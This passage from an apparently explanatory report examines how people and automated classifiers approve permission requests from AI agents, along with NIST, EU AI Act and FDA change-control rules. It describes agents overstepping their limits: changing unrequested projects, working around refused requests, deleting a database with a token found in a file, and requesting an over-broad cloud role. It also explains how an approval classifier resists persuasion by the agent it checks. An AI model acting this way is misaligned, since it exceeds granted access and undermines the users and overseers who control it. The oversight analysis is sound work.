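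A harness could separate the two decisions by running the approved command once and adding the proposed rule to a list for the user to review later. The list could show each rule's expiry date and an example of something else the rule would allow. The user would see a few more prompts in the meantime, but could consider the rule without holding up a task.

### How software practitioners decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied how people who build software respond to permission requests. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others to see whether they recognised the same patterns. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permissions, and they could give more than one answer to some of them:

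| Answer | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| I read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |
| I am more willing to grant read-only access | 98.1% |
| I would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |

One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another said that with three hours left before a deadline, they would read nothing and ship the result if it worked. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure, so software shouldn't treat it as evidence that the user wants the same answer in future. This is a good argument against any harness that turns repeated approvals into a permanent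 rule.

The interviews also show the difference between what an agent may do and what its user wants. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed other projects too, which no permission rule forbade. Another practitioner refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in some other way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

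Salerno and colleagues suggest that users should be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. At the shop, "don't query the payment table" would reject one action, while "don't do anything that requires payment details" would also stop the support agent from asking the billing agent for them.

Nearly all respondents are comfortable with read-only access, which is a little worrying because the PocketOS agent found the token it used to delete the database just by reading a file. Most respondents would refuse an agent's request for sensitive data, but they can't tell from a request to read a folder that one of its files contains a password.

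These answers are self-reported, and the respondents were volunteers from professional networks and online forums, so people with strong views about agents may be overrepresented. Respondents may also overestimate how careful they are. About 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic found when it tested people.

### What people approve in practice

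Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* takes the 93% figure as a sign that many approvals aren't meaningful reviews. But the approval rate alone can't show this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless.

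An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the test measured. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in automatic mode. Its published totals imply these results:

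| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to approve every command would have added only six refusals to the classifier's 937.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it was about to make automatic mode the default. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so real users might do better. But that doesn't easily explain why the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, because the testers had just as little to lose at the start.

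Experienced users of Claude Code also approve everything automatically more often than new users, and complex tasks get less supervision than simple ones. In data from Anthropic's public interface, a person seemed to be involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex.

### How automatic approval works, and how often it fails

The classifier that replaces the person in automatic mode reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving an action. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, a second check reasons about the same material before deciding. After three refusals in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

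In March 2026, Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went too far but got through, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data that got through, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that switching to automatic mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

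Anthropic's 0.4% false alarm rate can't be compared directly with the 9.7% that Sistla and colleagues measured, because Anthropic counted single actions and they counted whole runs. If each action has an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, a run of 25 actions has a 1 − 0.996^25 ≈ 9.5% chance of at least one.

Anthropic has also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own modes and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

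The classifier also checks some changes to permissions. Its default rules block the agent from editing its own permission settings or disabling logs. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account. The classifier flagged the role as far broader than the request. A tired person could easily have missed this, because approving an unfamiliar role name takes one click.

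### Microsoft's plan for temporary access

Another way to avoid lasting approvals is to make access temporary. On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced controls that would give an agent only what its current task needs and withdraw the access when the task ends. Riley (2026), in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*, describes how they fit together:

1. Dynamic Permissions grants access for one task, within limits set by the company.
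2. Dynamic Agent Risk keeps a risk score for each agent, which rises if the agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or the company intended.
3. Dynamic Conditional Access reduces the agent's access as the score rises. The agent might first lose the right to change data while keeping the right to read it. Next, a person might have to approve its more consequential actions. At the highest scores, the system isolates or stops it.

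An agent can't receive rights its sponsoring employee lacks, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026). Separate "Guardian Agents" investigate changes in the score and can restrict an agent themselves, while people keep control of the policy.

*Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (Digital Matters, 2026) cites a GeekWire report that the controls were in private preview in October, with wider release planned for Microsoft's conference in November. They require a licence that costs $99 per user per month, or a combination of two other products. Many small shops cannot afford them.

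Ending an agent's access when each task ends would solve much of the problem of forgotten permissions. But an agent with 200 tasks a day would then gain and lose access 200 times, creating far more change events than anyone could read. People would instead have to review the policy that sets what access each kind of task receives, and an edit to that policy would affect every later task.

The PocketOS case shows several gaps in the plan. A score that rises after bad behaviour may rise too late to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. Limiting the agent to the employee's rights gives little protection if the employee is the founder and can delete everything. If an agent finds a token for another company's service, limits on its Microsoft account may not affect what it does there. The score will also sometimes be wrong, and none of these accounts gives an error rate.

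### Human approval or automated rules

Fatigue doesn't affect automated rules, and in Anthropic's experiment they were much better than people at detecting dangerous commands. But that experiment tested single actions in a long series. Changes are rarer, and people seem to review some rarer requests more critically. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many who rejected a plan probably just disliked it and saw no danger in it, but they must at least have read it.

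A person can also know things that no rule contains, such as that the shop is about to change its refund policy or that the employee asking for access is leaving next week. People also have to write the rules. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies that the participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it. The participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make those decisions later, and most of the overreach went through because a person explicitly approved it.

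So the shop should have people decide the few changes that matter most, and use rules for the rest. One possible division follows the four severity levels, with each proposed change rated as if someone had authorised it:

| Level | Who decides | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A rule written in advance | The system records the change |
| Moderate | The person responsible for the agent | She reads what the change newly allows |
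| High | That person and a second one who didn't request the change | They examine its effects, test it and set an expiry date where possible |
| Critical | Nobody has shown that the change is authorised, so the shop suspends it | The shop decides on it as if someone had proposed it today |

In every row, an automated check should be able to refuse a change but not approve one above its level. The agent must never be the second person, even if it proposed the change for a good reason. This division works only if few changes fall in the upper rows. If the person responsible gets 50 requests a day, she will probably become as careless as the testers.

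### NIST's rules for change control

Organisations approved changes to computer systems long before they had agents. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is mandatory for US federal agencies, and many companies use it voluntarily. Four of its controls apply directly to the shop's new email tool (change A):

| Control | What it requires | What the shop would do |
|---|---|---|
| CM-3, change control | Decide which types of change need approval, review each one, record the decision and keep the records | List new tools and credentials as controlled changes, and approve the mail server before anyone connects it |
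| CM-4, impact analysis | Analyse the effects on security and privacy before making the change | Ask who can influence the emails, who can receive them and which private data the agent can read |
| CM-5, access restrictions | Define and enforce who may make changes | Let only named employees edit the list of tool servers or store a mail token |
| SI-7, integrity checks | Use tools to detect unauthorised changes, and respond to them | Compare the settings and tool definitions with their approved hashes, and disconnect the tool if they differ |

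The impact analysis is the most important step here because it should show that the email tool gives the agent the third of Meta's risky properties. The shop could then approve the tool on condition that nobody switches the agent to automatic mode. Without that condition, a colleague could make change C a week later, unaware that the email tool's approval depended on the old mode.

SP 800-53 also includes stricter options. One requires two people to authorise certain changes, though NIST doesn't include it in any of its standard sets of controls. Another requires the organisation to check that the affected controls still work after a change. For change A, an employee could do this by asking the agent to email an invented address and checking that the harness waits for approval.

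CM-3 leaves the organisation to decide which changes need approval. A company could follow it and still not require approval for saved "don't ask again" rules, because it wrote its list of changes when changing a permission required an administrator. The standard set of controls for low-impact systems also omits CM-3 and SI-7, while CM-4 and CM-5 apply at every impact level.

NIST is working on overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of system. The project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems until October 2026, when NIST renamed it *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* after an executive order told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". As of 20 October, NIST still listed the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposals. It has so far released only a concept paper, in August 2025,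 and an outline for AI that makes predictions, in January 2026. For now, a company with agents has to adapt the general controls itself.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The provider of such a system must complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market, to check that it meets the Act's requirements, including those for human oversight, accuracy and security. An agent that answers questions about parcels probably isn't high-risk. But suppose the shop buys a second agent to rank job applicants.

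Under Article 3, a later change to the system is a "substantial modification" if:

- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment; and
- it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. If the shop makes the modification itself, it takes on the provider's duties, which are much heavier than a customer's.

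Adding a tool could meet this definition. Suppose the provider assessed the recruiting agent as software that ranks applicants and leaves the decision to a recruiter. The shop then connects an email tool and lets the agent reject the bottom half by itself. This removes the recruiter's review, so it affects human oversight and arguably changes the system's purpose. Adding the tool probably isn't a substantial modification if the agent only uses it to send interview times to applicants the recruiter has chosen. It also wouldn't be one if the original assessment had already covered automatic rejections.

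The wording leaves it unclear whether a change "affects" compliance only when it breaks a requirement, or also when it makes the earlier evidence out of date. It is also unclear whether a provider that wrote "communication tools" in its assessment has foreseen an email tool. The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on how to apply these provisions.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. Recording new tools and permissions would be a natural way to meet this duty, although the article doesn't list them. Providers and the organisations using the systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, so AWS's default 90-day history of changes to its gateway would be too short.

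In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws. The recruiting agent's provider therefore has about another year to decide which tools its assessment should cover.

### The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

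The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter meant for developers of the most advanced models. Developers who sign it must update their safety report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to think that their case for accepting its risks no longer holds. The code's examples include a material change in the model's capabilities through access to additional tools, or in how people use the model or integrate it into other systems.

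A developer that gives its model a new built-in tool for controlling a computer might therefore have to revise the report. The shop has no such duty when it connects a mail server. But if 100,000 companies connect their agents to email in the same month, the model's use may have changed materially, even though each company made only a small change and the developer made none. To notice this, the developer would need to monitor integrations across all its customers.

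### Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a method for software that its makers expect to keep changing. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. According to the FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, the plan has three parts:

1. **The modifications:** which specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
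2. **The protocol:** how it will develop, test and release them, including the results each change must achieve.
3. **The impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol deals with the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, it might use images from a new scanner to retrain software that reads X-rays, as long as accuracy stays above the agreed level. A change outside the plan may need a new application. Similarly, the EU definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider planned in the original assessment.

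The shop could write a plan of this kind for the support agent. It might allow new tools that look up orders, stock or deliveries in the shop's own systems, as long as they can't write data or contact anyone. Before each tool goes live, an employee would test the agent on 100 invented tickets and check that it never revealed one customer's details to another. An email tool would fall outside the plan and need a separate decision.

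Such a plan is better than the policies in Yan's experiment in one respect, because the shop has to test each change against a standard it has already set. But 100 successful tests don't prove much about rare failures. If 3% of tickets caused a leak, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no leaks in 100 tests.

The comparison with medical devices also fails because a manufacturer controls its own software and can promise to follow a protocol, but the shop doesn't control every change to its support agent. The agent changes when the shop edits a rule, when the outside firm updates the ticket server, when Anthropic releases a new version of Claude Code and when the agent saves a note. A plan written by the shop binds only the shop, so it can't commit the outside firm or Anthropic to a protocol.

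### Changes that the rules leave undecided

The new version of the ticket server (change B) is the hardest case for all of these rules. NIST's controls require an impact analysis of changes to the shop's system, but the shop has to decide whether a server run by another firm belongs to that system. If it does, the shop must analyse code it can't see. The EU definition covers only changes to the AI system, and the provider of a high-risk agent could argue that an outside tool isn't part of that system. The shop can reduce the uncertainty with a contract that requires the firm running the server to announce any change in what the server reads, stores or sends.

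Short changes raise a different problem. If a recruiter switches the recruiting agent to automatic mode for an hour, there is no human oversight during that hour. Requiring a new conformity assessment for every such switch would be absurd, but an hour may be long enough for the agent to reject every applicant. The provider could avoid this problem by disabling automatic mode for that agent.

Neither NIST's controls nor the EU definition gives a threshold for several small changes that together alter what an agent can do. A company can set its own. For example, it could require a new assessment whenever a change gives an agent the third of Meta's three properties, or removes the need for a person's approval from an agent that already has all three. Both conditions depend on the agent's whole configuration, so the reviewer would have to check more than the latest edit.
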